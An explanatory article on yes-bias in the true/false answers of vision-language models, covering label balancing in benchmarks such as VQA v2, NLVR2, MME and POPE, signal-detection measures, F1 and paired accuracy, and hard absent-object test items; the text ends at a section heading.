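# Yes-bias in the true/false answers of vision-language models and the adversarial test items that expose it

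## What is yes-bias, and why does an equal number of true and false statements not remove it?

Yes-bias is a tendency to answer "Yes" or "True" more often than the share of true items warrants. Studies often find it in vision-language models, which are AI systems that take images and text as input and answer in text. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) uses "large vision-language model" only for systems limited to images and text, and "multimodal large language model" for the wider class that may also take in video or sound.

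The bias shows up in tests that give a model one or more images and a statement, which it must answer with "True" or "False". *Burn After Reading* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents TempVS, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items) about the order of events. One of its many stories consists of five images from a Flintstones cartoon. Fred drives his car, puts groceries on a fence, stands in a doorway with two bags and empties a bag on a table. In the last image, Wilma talks to someone in a room. "Fred drove his car before he carried the groceries" is true of this story, so it is a positive statement. Swapping the two halves gives a negative statement, "Fred carried the groceries before he drove his car". Both sentences mention the same man, car and groceries, so a model that only checks whether these appear somewhere in the images will answer "True" to both.

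One wrong "True" is just an error. The bias is a property of many answers taken together, and the basic measure needs only two numbers. The True-rate is the share of all answers that are "True" or "Yes", whether right or wrong. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, subtract from it the share of items for which "Yes" is correct:

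yes-bias = True-rate − share of positive statements

If 500 of 1,000 statements are true and a model answers "True" 700 times, the difference between the two rates is 20 percentage points. Real differences can be much larger. Chan and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5 7B, a small open model from 2023, on tests where roughly half the correct answers were "Yes", and on three of them it answered "Yes" more than 90% of the time. *VaPR* (2025) reports the same preference, but no figures as extreme, for versions of the newer Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL.

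The difference can also be negative. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some text-only language models lean strongly toward "Yes" and others strongly toward "No". In *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), which also studied text models, every combination of model and language leaned toward "No" on plain questions. Some vision-language models are exceptions too.

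### Errors that look the same

Suppose the options are "A. True" and "B. False", and the model picks A for the false sentence about Fred. It may have judged the sentence true, or it may favour the word "True" or whichever option comes first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) shows for text models that a single answer can't separate these explanations. The position effect is large enough to matter with images too. In *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, Zhang (2026) reversed the option list for seven vision-language models, and at least 3.5% of answers changed on every dataset, often far more.

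Yes-bias is different from sycophancy, which *PENDULUM* (2025) defines for models with vision as contradicting the visual evidence to agree with a belief or suggestion that the user has stated. In the Fred example, no user has stated a belief, and the model is only asked to judge a sentence. A model might still treat a bare statement as something its user believes, and then the two errors would be hard to tell apart from its answers alone.

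Papers differ in what they call hallucination. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) uses the word for generated content with no basis in the visual input, such as a dog in the description of a picture without one. Chan and colleagues also count yes-bias as a single-word form of hallucination. They still distinguish it from invention in free descriptions, and their results give some support for this, because the change they made inside the model to reduce "Yes" answers affected yes/no responses much more strongly than other kinds of output. A model could describe the Fred story without a mistake and still answer "True" to both sentences about it.

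### What label balance does

Test designers usually guard against a constant answer with label balance, an equal number of positive and negative statements. Its effect is easiest to see in a model that ignores its input altogether. Let p be the share of positive statements, and let the model answer "True" at random with probability t. Its expected accuracy is

p·t + (1 − p)(1 − t)

If 68% of the statements are true, a model that always answers "True" scores 68%, and one that always answers "False" scores 32%. If half are true, any model that answers without regard to the statement has an expected score of 50%, however often it answers "True".

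So balance takes away the reward for saying "True" all the time, and leaves the habit where it was. The model is the same model and answers each item as it did before; only the mix of items has changed. For a pure guesser, accuracy now carries no information about the lean at all, because always "True", always "False" and a coin toss earn the same 50%. What balance does offer is a clean reference point: any True-rate above 50% is excess. But somebody has to count the answers to see it. (Balance in the training data is another matter, since training does change a model.)

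A test can also have an even split of true and false statements at one level but not at another. An even split at each level blocks a different way to score points without comparing the statement with the image.

### Balance over the whole test

An even split across the whole test stops a model from scoring well by always giving the same answer, but it does very little else. *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015), an early paper on visual question answering, the task of answering free-form questions about images, studied yes/no questions about clipart scenes. In the dataset it started from, answering "yes" to everything scored about 68%. An even split would have lowered that score to 50%, but models also gained almost nothing from seeing the images. A text-only baseline, which answers without seeing them, scored 78.9%, and the best model with access to the scenes scored 79.2%,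 only 0.3 points higher.

The wording revealed so much about the answer because people had written the questions while looking at the pictures. Hardly anyone asks whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless there is one. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that, in a similar collection of questions about photographs, the answer was "yes" for 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those beginning "Is the man standing". The pattern can be counterintuitive. In the clipart set, the answer to questions beginning "are there leaves on" was nearly always "no", because people thought to ask about leaves when the trees were bare.

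Goyal and colleagues note that an even distribution of answers over the whole test, P(A), does not make the distribution even for a given question, P(A|Q). In the extreme case, half the questions have the answer "yes" whatever the image, and the other half have the answer "no". The labels are perfectly balanced, but a model that has learned the answer to each wording scores 100% without using the images.

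### Balance per statement

The solution is to use each statement twice, once with an image that makes it true and once with an image that makes it false. A model without access to the image will give the same answer both times, so it gets exactly one right.

Zhang and colleagues did this with clipart because clipart is easy to edit. They showed crowdworkers a scene, a question and its answer, and asked for the smallest change that would flip the answer. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?" a worker could drag the sun into open sky. Workers could not flip the answer for about 6% of the test scenes because the clipart library lacked the parts they needed. It had no rain, for example, so nobody could change the answer to "Is it raining?" to "yes". For another 15% or so, the most common answer among ten annotators was not the one the scene's creator intended. So about a fifth of the scenes in the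 "balanced" test set had no usable counterpart with the opposite answer.

Even so, the wording alone no longer helped much in predicting the answer. On the new test, a text-only model trained on balanced data scored 63.3%, slightly below the 63.9% for answering "no" every time. Both figures exceed 50% because the scoring gives partial credit where annotators disagreed. The best model that also saw the scenes reached 74.7%, so the scenes now added about 11 points.

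Paired accuracy, which gives a model credit only if it answers correctly for both scenes in a pair, shows answering habits more clearly than accuracy on individual scenes. The text-only model necessarily scored zero because it could not tell the two scenes apart. A coin toss for each scene would get 25% of pairs right. The best model with vision, after training on the original unbalanced questions, scored only 9.8%, even though it got well over half of the individual scenes right. It scored so far below a coin toss mostly because it gave both scenes the same answer. After training on balanced pairs, the same design reached 34.7% on the same test, so the improvement came from the training. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) explains that the model judges each scene separately, so it could not have raised its score by forcing opposite answers onto the two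 scenes.

Photographs cannot be edited that way, so for VQA v2, the second edition of the question set on photographs, Goyal and colleagues showed workers the 24 photographs most similar to the original. The workers had to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. For 22% of the questions, they chose "not possible". For example, the collection may have no photograph for which the answer to "is the woman flying?" is "yes". For about 9% of the questions, new annotators gave the chosen photograph the same answer as the original.

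Existing systems did badly on the balanced photographs. MCB, which had won the 2016 challenge on the original questions, fell from 81.2% to 70.4% on yes/no questions when tested on them without retraining. Training on the full balanced set, which was about twice as large, raised its score to 77.4%. Another system, trained on the old data, gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of pairs across all question types. Balanced training cut that to 49.4%, which is still high for pairs chosen because their answers differ. The wording of the questions also still helped predict the answers. A text-only model trained on the new data scored 67.0% on yes/no questions, against 61.2% for a constant "yes".

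Balancing true and false answers for each statement prevents a model from guessing the answer from the wording, to the extent that the pairing succeeds. However, a model that answers "yes" to both members of every pair still scores 50%.

### Balance per image

Even if each statement occurs with both labels, some images may be paired mostly with true statements and others mostly with false ones. A model could then learn which images go with "True" and ignore the statement. To prevent this, each image needs an equal number of true and false statements.

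NLVR2 is instructive because its designers took great care over the wording. In *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs*, Suhr, Zhou and colleagues (2018) collected 107,292 items, each with one sentence and two photographs side by side. A worker saw four photo pairs, picked two, and wrote a sentence that was true of those two and false of the others. Each sentence therefore entered the collection with both labels, although later checks removed some items. Tests with partial input found little sign of shortcuts. A text-only network scored 51.1% and 51.4% on the two test sets, exactly what a constant "True" would earn, and a network that saw only the photographs scored 51.9% on both, while people scored about 96%.

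Workers could choose which photo pairs their sentence would be true for, and this allowed the photographs to hint at the label. Many photo pairs went through the writing task twice and so appeared with two different sentences. If the photographs gave no hint of the label, about half of these pairs should have received the same label both times. Suhr and Artzi (2019), in *NLVR2 Visual Bias Analysis*, counted 33,866 such pairs in the training data and found that 21,267 (62.8%) had the same label both times. Of the 345 pairs that appeared three times, 37% had the same label every time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

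Suhr and Artzi explain that a worker who needs a sentence true of exactly two photo pairs will prefer the two that most resemble each other, and that a second worker given the same four pairs would tend to choose the same two. Assigning the labels at random would have avoided this but made a hard writing task much harder, and sometimes impossible. They add that the clue may be useless once a photo pair is shown without the other three in its group. That is a fair point about pairs used twice, but a weaker one about pairs used more often, some of which had appeared in different groups of four and still kept their label more often than expected by chance.

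Suhr and Artzi calculated the most a model could gain from this on the development set, a portion of the data held out from training. A model that ignored every sentence but always gave the most common label for each photo pair would score 83.53%. Of the 6,982 items, 1,120 involve a photo pair that occurs only once, and the calculation counts those as correct. The rest involve photo pairs that occur twice. If labels were assigned by coin toss, the same strategy would still score 75% on those items and about 79% on the whole set. The workers' choices therefore account for about four or five points of the score, rather than the thirty or so by which it exceeds 50%.

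To remove the visual clue, Suhr and Artzi made a balanced subset of only the photo pairs that occur once with a true sentence and once with a false one, which left 2,300 development items. They put the photo pairs with a repeated label into a separate "unbalanced" subset of 3,562. Scores barely changed on the balanced subset, though they should have dropped sharply if models had relied on the clue. LXMERT, one of the two leading systems they checked, went from 74.9% on the full development set to 74.0% on the balanced subset, and on one of the test sets it rose slightly, from 76.2% to 76.6%. The clue was real, but these systems had made little use of it. Suhr and Artzi still added the subsets to the official release, and a public copy of the data, lmms-lab's *NLVR2*, keeps the two in separate folders.

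They also recommended going back to the original NLVR, a test that uses computer-drawn shapes instead of photographs. Each image that makes a sentence true is paired with one that has the same objects in a different arrangement and makes the sentence false. This design controls both wording and image content, though the split is not quite even, with 56.2% of the items in the public test set being true.

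The controls on that test kept models' scores low but did not stop them from giving one answer far more often than the other. In *A Surprising Failure?*, Wu, Brantley and Artzi (2024) gave the test's 5,940 items to three models available at the end of 2023. IDEFICS, an open model with 9 billion parameters, answered "True" 5,826 times, or 98% of the time. Its accuracy was 55.9%, slightly below what it would have scored by always answering "True". Wu and colleagues had chosen its prompt from eight candidates for accuracy on a sample of 100 items, but this did not prevent the near-constant answer. Google's Gemini Pro answered "True" only 16% of the time, with an accuracy of 49.9%. When the prompt for IDEFICS included five worked examples, its share of "True" answers fell from 98% to 24%.

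### Balance per option position

The last level concerns the layout of the answer options. If "True" is always option A, a model that always picks A will have a True-rate of 100% even if it has no preference for the word. Alternating the order prevents this. "True" is then A in half the items and B in the other half, so a model that always picks A has a True-rate of 50%, provided that the order is unrelated to the label.

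TempVS alternates its options in this way. It also pairs its statements, like the two about Fred, so that the same images appear with both a true sentence and a false one. But each sentence belongs to one story and has one label, so its wording could still hint at the answer. Song and colleagues therefore used text-only models to filter out items that were easy to answer without the images. Models still tended to answer "True" more often, even though the labels were spread evenly over both option letters. Alternating the options cannot remove a preference for the word "True" itself, because a model can choose that word whichever letter it appears under.

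## How should accuracy on true and on false statements be read together?

Every valid answer in a true/false test falls into one of four groups, and the published measures of yes-bias are different ways of combining the four counts. Suppose an invented model A answers 500 positive and 500 negative statements:

| Model A | Answered "True" | Answered "False" |
|---|---|---|
| 500 positive statements | 450 (hits) | 50 (misses) |
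| 500 negative statements | 350 (false alarms) | 150 (correct rejections) |

Positive accuracy is 450/500, or 90%. Negative accuracy is 150/500, or 30%, which makes the false-alarm rate 70%. Because the two groups have the same size, overall accuracy is the plain average of 90% and 30%, which is 60%. The True-rate is the average of positive accuracy and the false-alarm rate, so

True-rate = 50% + (positive accuracy − negative accuracy) / 2

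A's two accuracies differ by 60 points. In a balanced test, half of that gap is the excess of "True" answers over 50%, so A's True-rate is 80%. Both accuracies can also be calculated from the overall accuracy and this excess. For A, positive accuracy is 60 + 30 = 90%, and negative accuracy is 60 − 30 = 30%.

When the labels are unbalanced, each accuracy counts in proportion to its share of the items. The difference between the True-rate and the share of positive statements then has a simple form:

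yes-bias = (false alarms − misses) / all answers

For A, this is (350 − 50)/1,000, or 30 points. A value of zero means only that the two kinds of error are equally common, and both may be very common.

An invented model B gets 60% of the true statements and 60% of the false statements right. It has 300 hits, 200 misses, 200 false alarms and 300 correct rejections, so its accuracy is also 60% and its True-rate is 50%. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy would list A and B as tied.

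### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on human perception, separates how well a model tells true from false statements from how readily it answers "True". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. In a true/false test, the evidence is a single number for how well the statement seems to fit the images. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence for positive and for negative statements, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. With H for positive accuracy and F for the false-alarm rate,

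d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) writes the same model the other way round for a human memory task. In the terms used here, with Φ as the inverse of z:

share of positive statements answered "True" = Φ(d′/2 − c)

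share of negative statements answered "True" = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Both lines assume that the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for positive and negative statements. This is the equal-variance assumption. Setting c to zero gives the accuracy that a model would reach with a neutral threshold, Φ(d′/2):

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive accuracy (H) | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 70% | 40% |
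| z(H) | 1.28 | 0.25 |
| z(F) | 0.52 | −0.25 |
| d′ | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| c | −0.90 | 0 |
| Accuracy with a neutral threshold | 65% | 60% |

On this account A is the more sensitive model, and its lean towards "True" costs it about five points of accuracy.

Real models can show the same reversal. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 18 open models two photographs side by side and asked whether they were of the same individual animal. When photographs were paired without regard to appearance, Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 55.9% right and Molmo2-8B 57.8%, but Qwen had the higher d′, 0.66 against 0.49. A d′ of 0.66 would give about 63% accuracy with a neutral threshold, so Qwen's threshold was probably far from neutral.

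Sensitivity (d′) can also be negative. In the hardest set, each pair of photographs showed either different animals that looked alike or the same animal looking different. On this set, 17 of the 18 models had a negative d′, between −0.93 and −0.09, meaning they answered "yes" more often for different animals than for the same one. Guessing gives a d′ near zero, so a clearly negative value suggests that a cue misled the models, in this case overall resemblance.

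The criterion c measures the threshold relative to the midpoint between the average evidence for positive and negative statements, so it can change with the items even when the threshold doesn't. Suppose the evidence averages 1 for positive statements and −1 for negative ones, with a spread of 1 and the threshold at 0. Then c is 0. If harder negative statements raise their average to 0, the threshold stays at 0, but the false-alarm rate rises from 16% to 50%, d′ falls from 2 to 1, and c drops to −0.5. Rayeed and colleagues found a negative c for 17 of their 18 models, and it became more negative as the pairs got harder. They conclude that models answer "yes" more often as the task gets harder. That describes the answers fairly, but it doesn't show that the models lowered their thresholds.

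### How far to trust d′

A's lead over B depends on the normal curves. The same numbers also fit perfectly if each model can determine the answer to 20% of the items and guesses on the rest, with A guessing "True" 87.5% of the time and B 50%. A's accuracy on positive statements is then 20% + 70% = 90% and its false-alarm rate is 70%, while B's figures are 60% and 40%. On this account the two models are equally able, and changing how often A guesses "True" would leave its accuracy on a balanced test at 60%. The four counts are not enough to tell which account is right, since each account fits two unknowns to two rates for each model.

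A second set of answers from the same model, collected after something has shifted its lean toward one answer, can test whether signal detection theory applies. If it does, the criterion c should change and the sensitivity d′ should stay the same. *Represented but misread* (2026) ran this kind of check on text models and found that the prediction held approximately, but also that the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt. When the prompt stated how common each class was, the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds between two answers) of the instruction-trained Gemma 3 4B shifted by 10.65 with one wording and by 5.61 with another. A value of c is therefore of little use without its prompt. The evidence is thinner for vision-language models, and it is sensible to also report an index that doesn't assume normal distributions, such as the A′ that Zhou (2026) reports in *FearCaut-Qwen*.

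Rates of 0% or 100% cause a different problem, because z is then infinite. Zhou's baseline, a system built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge earthquake damage, flagged 10 of 37 unsafe buildings and none of the 28 others. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. The rates become 10.5/38 (27.6%) and 0.5/29 (1.7%). These give a d′ of 1.52 and a c of +1.35, a strong lean to "no". But the result depends partly on the size of the test. With no false alarms among 280 buildings instead of 28, d′ would be about 2.3.

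### Limits of paired accuracy

Where each positive item has a matching negative one, paired accuracy adds information, but the two separate accuracies already confine it to a range. A model can't get more pairs right than it gets positive items right, or negative ones. At worst, its errors on positive and on negative items all fall in different pairs. With N for negative accuracy,

max(0, H + N − 1) ≤ paired accuracy ≤ min(H, N)

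Paired accuracy can range from 20% to 30% for model A and from 20% to 60% for model B. If success on one member of a pair is independent of success on the other, paired accuracy is H × N, which is 27% for A and 36% for B.

Multiplying accuracy on true statements by accuracy on false statements gives 100% × 0% = 0% for always answering "True" and 50% × 50% = 25% for coin-tossing. Guessing "True" independently on each statement with probability t gives t(1 − t), which peaks at 25% when t is one half.

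*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that asks two questions about each image, one whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no". Its paired measure, accuracy+, is the percentage of images for which a model answers both questions correctly. This is added to ordinary accuracy, so the maximum score for each subtask is 200. Always giving the same answer scores 50 + 0, and guessing at random scores 50 + 25 on average. PandaGPT, an early open model, scored exactly 50% accuracy and 0% accuracy+ on the counting, position, colour and text-reading subtasks.

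With valid answers, a pair with exactly one correct answer is a pair where the model gave the same answer twice. The share of such pairs is therefore

2 × (accuracy − paired accuracy)

PandaGPT gave the same answer to both questions about every image in those four subtasks. On the position questions, GPT-4V had 65% accuracy and 30% accuracy+, so it repeated its answer on 70% of the images, or 21 of 30. GIT2, an older model, had lower accuracy (60%) but higher accuracy+ (36.7%), and repeated its answer on 14 images. These figures don't show whether the repeated answer was "yes" or "no". Determining that requires either separate positive and negative accuracy or the True-rate.

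### Why F1 misleads

F1 combines precision, the share of "True" answers that are right, with recall, which is positive accuracy. In terms of the counts it is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The F1 score does not count correct rejections. On a balanced test of 1,000 items, a model that always says "Yes" has 500 hits, 500 false alarms and no misses, so its F1 is 1,000/1,500, or 67%. A model that is equally accurate on true and false statements has an F1 equal to its accuracy, so it needs more than 67% accuracy to score higher than the always-"Yes" model, which ignores the images.

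Models A and B have the same accuracy, but A's F1 is 69% and B's is 60%. A model with A's two accuracies swapped, 30% on positive statements and 90% on negative ones, has an F1 of 43%. F1 is therefore higher for a lean towards "True" than for an equally strong lean towards "False". Computing F1 for "False" answers instead reverses the order, and averaging the two versions gives A 56%, below B's 60%.

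This matters because F1 is a standard measure for POPE, a widely used test that asks whether a named object is in a photograph. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) lists POPE's official measures as F1, precision, recall and the share of "yes" answers. Reporting that share next to F1 is a reasonable safeguard. Liu, Deng and Zach (2025) report both in *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* and treat a 50% share as the ideal.

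### Differences and error ratios

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) measure a model's lean toward "yes" or "no" in two ways in *HallusionBench*, a set of yes/no questions about original and edited figures. Their "yes percentage difference" is the yes-bias in the formula above. Their "false positive ratio" is the share of wrong responses that are "yes", and they call a model more robust when this ratio is close to 0.5.

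A ratio of 0.5 is neutral only if the labels are balanced. A coin toss is wrong on half of the positive items and half of the negative ones, so its ratio equals the share of negative items. In HallusionBench, the random baseline has a ratio of 0.57 and a difference of +0.08, consistent with a test where about 42–43% of the correct answers are "yes". Compared with that baseline, GPT-4V (0.60 and +0.07, with human graders) shows almost no bias, while LLaVA-1.5 13B (0.76 and +0.27) shows a large bias toward "yes".

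The ratio also ignores the number of errors. A model that makes one error in 1,000 answers gets a ratio of 1 if that error is a false alarm, which is higher than model A's 0.875. A model can also lower its ratio by answering "uncertain" to questions with an image, because Guan and colleagues count those replies as wrong but not as "yes" responses.

The ratio is more useful with accuracy beside it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IllusionBench+*, a benchmark of visual illusions, divide false alarms by the sum of false alarms and misses. They made 57% of their statements false to counteract yes-bias, so here too a coin toss would score about 0.57. LLaVA-1.5 13B was wrong on 31% of the items, and 84% of its errors were false alarms. That makes false alarms 26% of all items, or 46% of the negative ones, and leaves a negative accuracy of 54%. The last two columns below come from the same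 arithmetic:

| Model on IllusionBench+ | Accuracy | False positive ratio | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 43% | 0.999 | about 100% | about 1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 69% | 0.837 | 88% | 54% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 70% | 0.232 | 46% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 0.373 | 72% | 87% |

LLaVA-1.5 13B and LLaVA-NeXT are one point apart in accuracy and have opposite leans. LLaVA-1.5 7B scores what a constant "True" would earn.

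*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) reports negative accuracy as the "true negative rate". It also reports a "prediction balance offset", which is the percentage of "yes" answers minus 50. On a balanced test, this offset equals the yes percentage difference, but on IllusionBench+ a perfect model would score −7.

### The discrimination score of Visual Sanad

*Visual Sanad* (Abtahi, Shahid and Maksud, 2026) tests whether models accept false citations of the Qur'an. Each image shows an English quotation and a verse reference, and the model must answer VALID, INVALID or ABSTAIN. Each of 100 verses appears with one correct and three wrong references, and each pairing appears in six visual designs, which makes 600 valid and 1,800 invalid images. Always answering VALID would give 25% accuracy, and always answering INVALID would give 75%.

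Accuracy is therefore a poor guide, and the paper adds a discrimination score:

discrimination = 100 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate

If every answer is a valid true or false, this equals H + N − 1, or Youden's index. Paired accuracy cannot be lower than this value. The index is zero for a model that always gives the same answer, and it does not depend on the proportion of true and false statements. On a balanced test it is just accuracy on another scale, so models A and B both score 20.

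With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 99.8 and GPT-4o 83.4. The eight open models scored between 0.5 and 12.2, and most of them answered VALID on more than 90% of the images. They read the references correctly in at least 99.8% of cases, so misreading doesn't explain their low scores. Even GPT-4o leaned towards acceptance, with 14.9% false accepts against 1.7% false rejects.

Abtahi and colleagues also tried a cautious prompt, which told models not to treat decoration or "verified" headers as evidence. The results for two open models show why one number is not enough. The values of d′ and c below follow from the published error rates, ignoring the rare abstentions:

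| Model and prompt | Accuracy | False accepts | False rejects | Discrimination | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, plain | 52.0% | 52.2% | 35.7% | 12.2 | 0.31 | −0.21 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, cautious | 56.1% | 43.2% | 46.0% | 10.8 | 0.27 | +0.04 |
| InternVL3.5-38B, plain | 36.0% | 81.6% | 10.8% | 7.6 | 0.34 | −1.07 |
| InternVL3.5-38B, cautious | 52.6% | 48.1% | 42.8% | 9.1 | 0.23 | −0.07 |

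For InternVL3.5-38B, accuracy rose by almost 17 points, mainly because the model answered INVALID more often and three quarters of the images are invalid. Discrimination rose slightly while d′ fell. The two measures can disagree because a percentage point near 0% or 100% corresponds to more standard deviations than one near 50%. Neither change is large enough to show whether the model became better or worse at the task. But c clearly shifted, and the paper likewise concludes that for weaker models the prompt mostly moves the threshold.

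The visual designs also affected how often models accepted false references. A header such as "Verified Qur'anic Citation" raised InternVL3.5-38B's false-accept rate from 69% to 89% but lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's from 51% to 34%. Because the breakdown by design gives only false accepts, we can't tell whether the headers changed each model's threshold for accepting a reference or its ability to tell right references from wrong ones.

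Accuracy on false statements also depends on which ones a test contains. GPT-4o accepted 3% of wrong references to a distant verse in the same chapter, but 24% of those to a similarly worded verse in another chapter.

### Answers that are neither "True" nor "False"

The formulas so far assume that every answer is valid. Suppose that, on the 500 negative statements, a model answers "False" 150 times and "True" 250 times, and gives 100 invalid replies that are neither. Its negative accuracy is 30%, like A's, but its false-alarm rate is 50%, compared with A's 70%. If the evaluator drops the invalid replies, negative accuracy becomes 150/400, or 37.5%. All three figures are defensible, so evaluators have to publish the number of invalid replies.

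In MME, GPT-4V scored 0% on both measures for questions about celebrities. If it had given valid answers, it would have had to get all 340 wrong, so it almost certainly refused to identify people. Scoring refusals as errors is harsh but clear, though it would be a mistake to treat them as evidence of a bias toward yes or no.

Some evaluators ask another language model to grade the replies. In HallusionBench, GPT-4's grading was close to that of humans. GPT-4V's yes percentage difference was 0.058 when GPT-4 graded the replies and 0.066 when people did. In IllusionBench+, a language model voted five times on each answer, and people then rechecked only the answers it had marked wrong, so any mistakes they found could only raise the scores. Abtahi and colleagues sent empty or unreadable replies back to the model until none remained. This avoids having to grade such replies, but it gives some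 items a second chance.

### Confidence intervals

With 500 statements of each kind, the 95% interval is about ±2.6 points for A's positive accuracy and ±4.0 points for its negative accuracy. For d′ it is ±0.19 for A and ±0.16 for B. The two d′ values differ by 0.25, with a margin of about ±0.25, so the difference is barely distinguishable from zero. The c values differ by 0.90, with a margin of ±0.12. A thousand items are therefore plenty to establish a yes-bias as strong as A's, but hardly enough to tell which model is more sensitive.

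These margins assume that the items are independent, but matched items are not. The Visual Sanad paper warns against treating its 2,400 images, which come from 100 verses, as independent. In the extreme case, where a model's success depends only on the verse, the real intervals would be almost five times as wide as the naive ones (√24 ≈ 4.9). One remedy is the bootstrap, which recalculates a measure on many random resamples of the data. Rayeed and colleagues used 2,000 resamples for their accuracy intervals. With matched items, the resampling should draw whole pairs, stories or verses.

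When two prompts or models answer the same items, comparing them item by item is more precise than comparing their overall scores. McNemar's test does this using only the items where the results differ. In Visual Sanad, Qwen3-VL-32B accepted 164 invalid images with the plain prompt but not the cautious one, and 2 with the cautious prompt but not the plain one. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. But the test covered only invalid images, so a model that rejected every image under the cautious prompt would also have shown a significant improvement.

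### When answer probabilities are available

A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If evaluators can access those probabilities, they can score each item by the log-odds of "True" over "False" and try every threshold. Plotting positive accuracy against the false-alarm rate at each threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen positive statement scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Calculating the area doesn't require assuming that the scores follow normal curves. If the equal-variance assumption held, the area would be about 70% for model A and 64% for model B.

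The area depends only on the order of the scores, which is useful because their scale varies a lot between models. In *Represented but misread*, log-odds for texts of the same class had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.53 in base models and 0.61 to 2.89 after further training.

The method requires the answer to come right at the start of the reply, since after a page of reasoning the probabilities mostly reflect what the model has already written. The evaluator must also read the right tokens. "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a leading space can be three separate tokens, and *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* compares a two-token readout with an eight-token one that includes such variants. The paper surveyed published baselines but could not verify which readout any of them had used.

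The area also does not measure the lean. A model that answers "True" to everything can still have an area of 90% if it is slightly less sure about the false statements. The area can therefore replace d′, but it still has to be reported with the True-rate or c.

### What to print

Chan and colleagues come close to a full set: besides the two rates that define yes-bias, they give accuracy and paired accuracy. A complete account of a true/false test would contain:

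- the number of "True", "False" and invalid answers, separately for positive and negative statements
- positive and negative accuracy, with intervals that allow for matched or related items
- the True-rate beside the share of positive statements
- paired accuracy where items are matched, with the 25% for coin-tossing as a reference
- d′ and c with the correction used, or the area under the ROC curve together with c
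- the exact prompt, the order of the options and the rule for reading answers

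## How do adversarial samples from single images expose the bias?

How often a model wrongly answers "Yes" depends a great deal on the false items in the test. LLaVA-1.5 7B answers "Yes" to half the questions in one balanced test and to 95% of those in another. The tests with the highest rates use adversarial samples, which here means natural items that someone chose or built because models tend to get them wrong. (In computer security the same term usually means an image with pixels altered to fool a model, which is a separate subject.)

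Researchers build such items in three ways. They ask about an absent object that usually accompanies the objects in the picture, such as a couch in a room that has chairs but no couch. They make minimal pairs, two items that differ in one image or one phrase and have opposite answers. They also search ordinary photographs for cases that models get wrong.

### Absent objects that fit the scene

The POPE test grew out of a study of the objects that models invent when they describe images. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) had early models describe photographs from MSCOCO, a collection in which annotators have marked 80 kinds of object. In four models, 42% to 55% of the invented objects were among the ten most common kinds in the collection. When the photograph showed a dining table, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among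 the ten kinds that appear most often with dining tables.

Li and colleagues then took 500 photographs with more than three marked objects each and wrote six questions per photograph, all of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". Three of the six name objects that are present. The other three name absent objects, and POPE has three versions that differ in how these are chosen:

- random: any absent objects
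- popular: the absent objects that are most common in the whole collection
- adversarial: the absent objects that most often appear together with the ones in the photograph

Chan and colleagues use a photograph of a chair, a person and a dining table as an example. The question is about an airplane in the random version, a car in the popular version and a couch in the adversarial version.

Three of the five models Li and colleagues tested answered "Yes" to more than 95% of the questions in every version. MultiModal-GPT answered "No" only once in the 3,000 random questions, correctly, and never in the other two versions. LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, answered "Yes" for about 91% of the randomly chosen absent objects. Most of those objects had no particular connection with the scene, so hard negatives can't explain the result. Li and colleagues warn that they identified answers by matching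 words, which can fail when a reply contains neither "Yes" nor "No".

InstructBLIP, the most accurate of the five, looks much more moderate, with a True-rate of 55% on random items, 63% on popular ones and 69% on adversarial ones. But its false-alarm rate rises from 16% to 31% to 45%, while its positive accuracy stays between 93% and 94%.

Two of the checks that Li and colleagues ran are weaker evidence about the yes-bias than they seem. They asked LLaVA the questions in four different wordings and took the small spread in F1, from 66.7% to 68.7%, as a sign that POPE is stable. But always answering "Yes" gives an F1 of 66.7%, so the scores would barely change as long as LLaVA kept saying "Yes" to nearly everything. They also compared InstructBLIP's answers with its image descriptions. It answered "Yes" for all 664 objects it had mentioned, and it had mentioned none of the 1,303 objects for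 which it answered "No". That is good evidence that its "No" answers are meaningful, but a model that answers "Yes" too often would also pass this check.

### A lean, or harder negatives?

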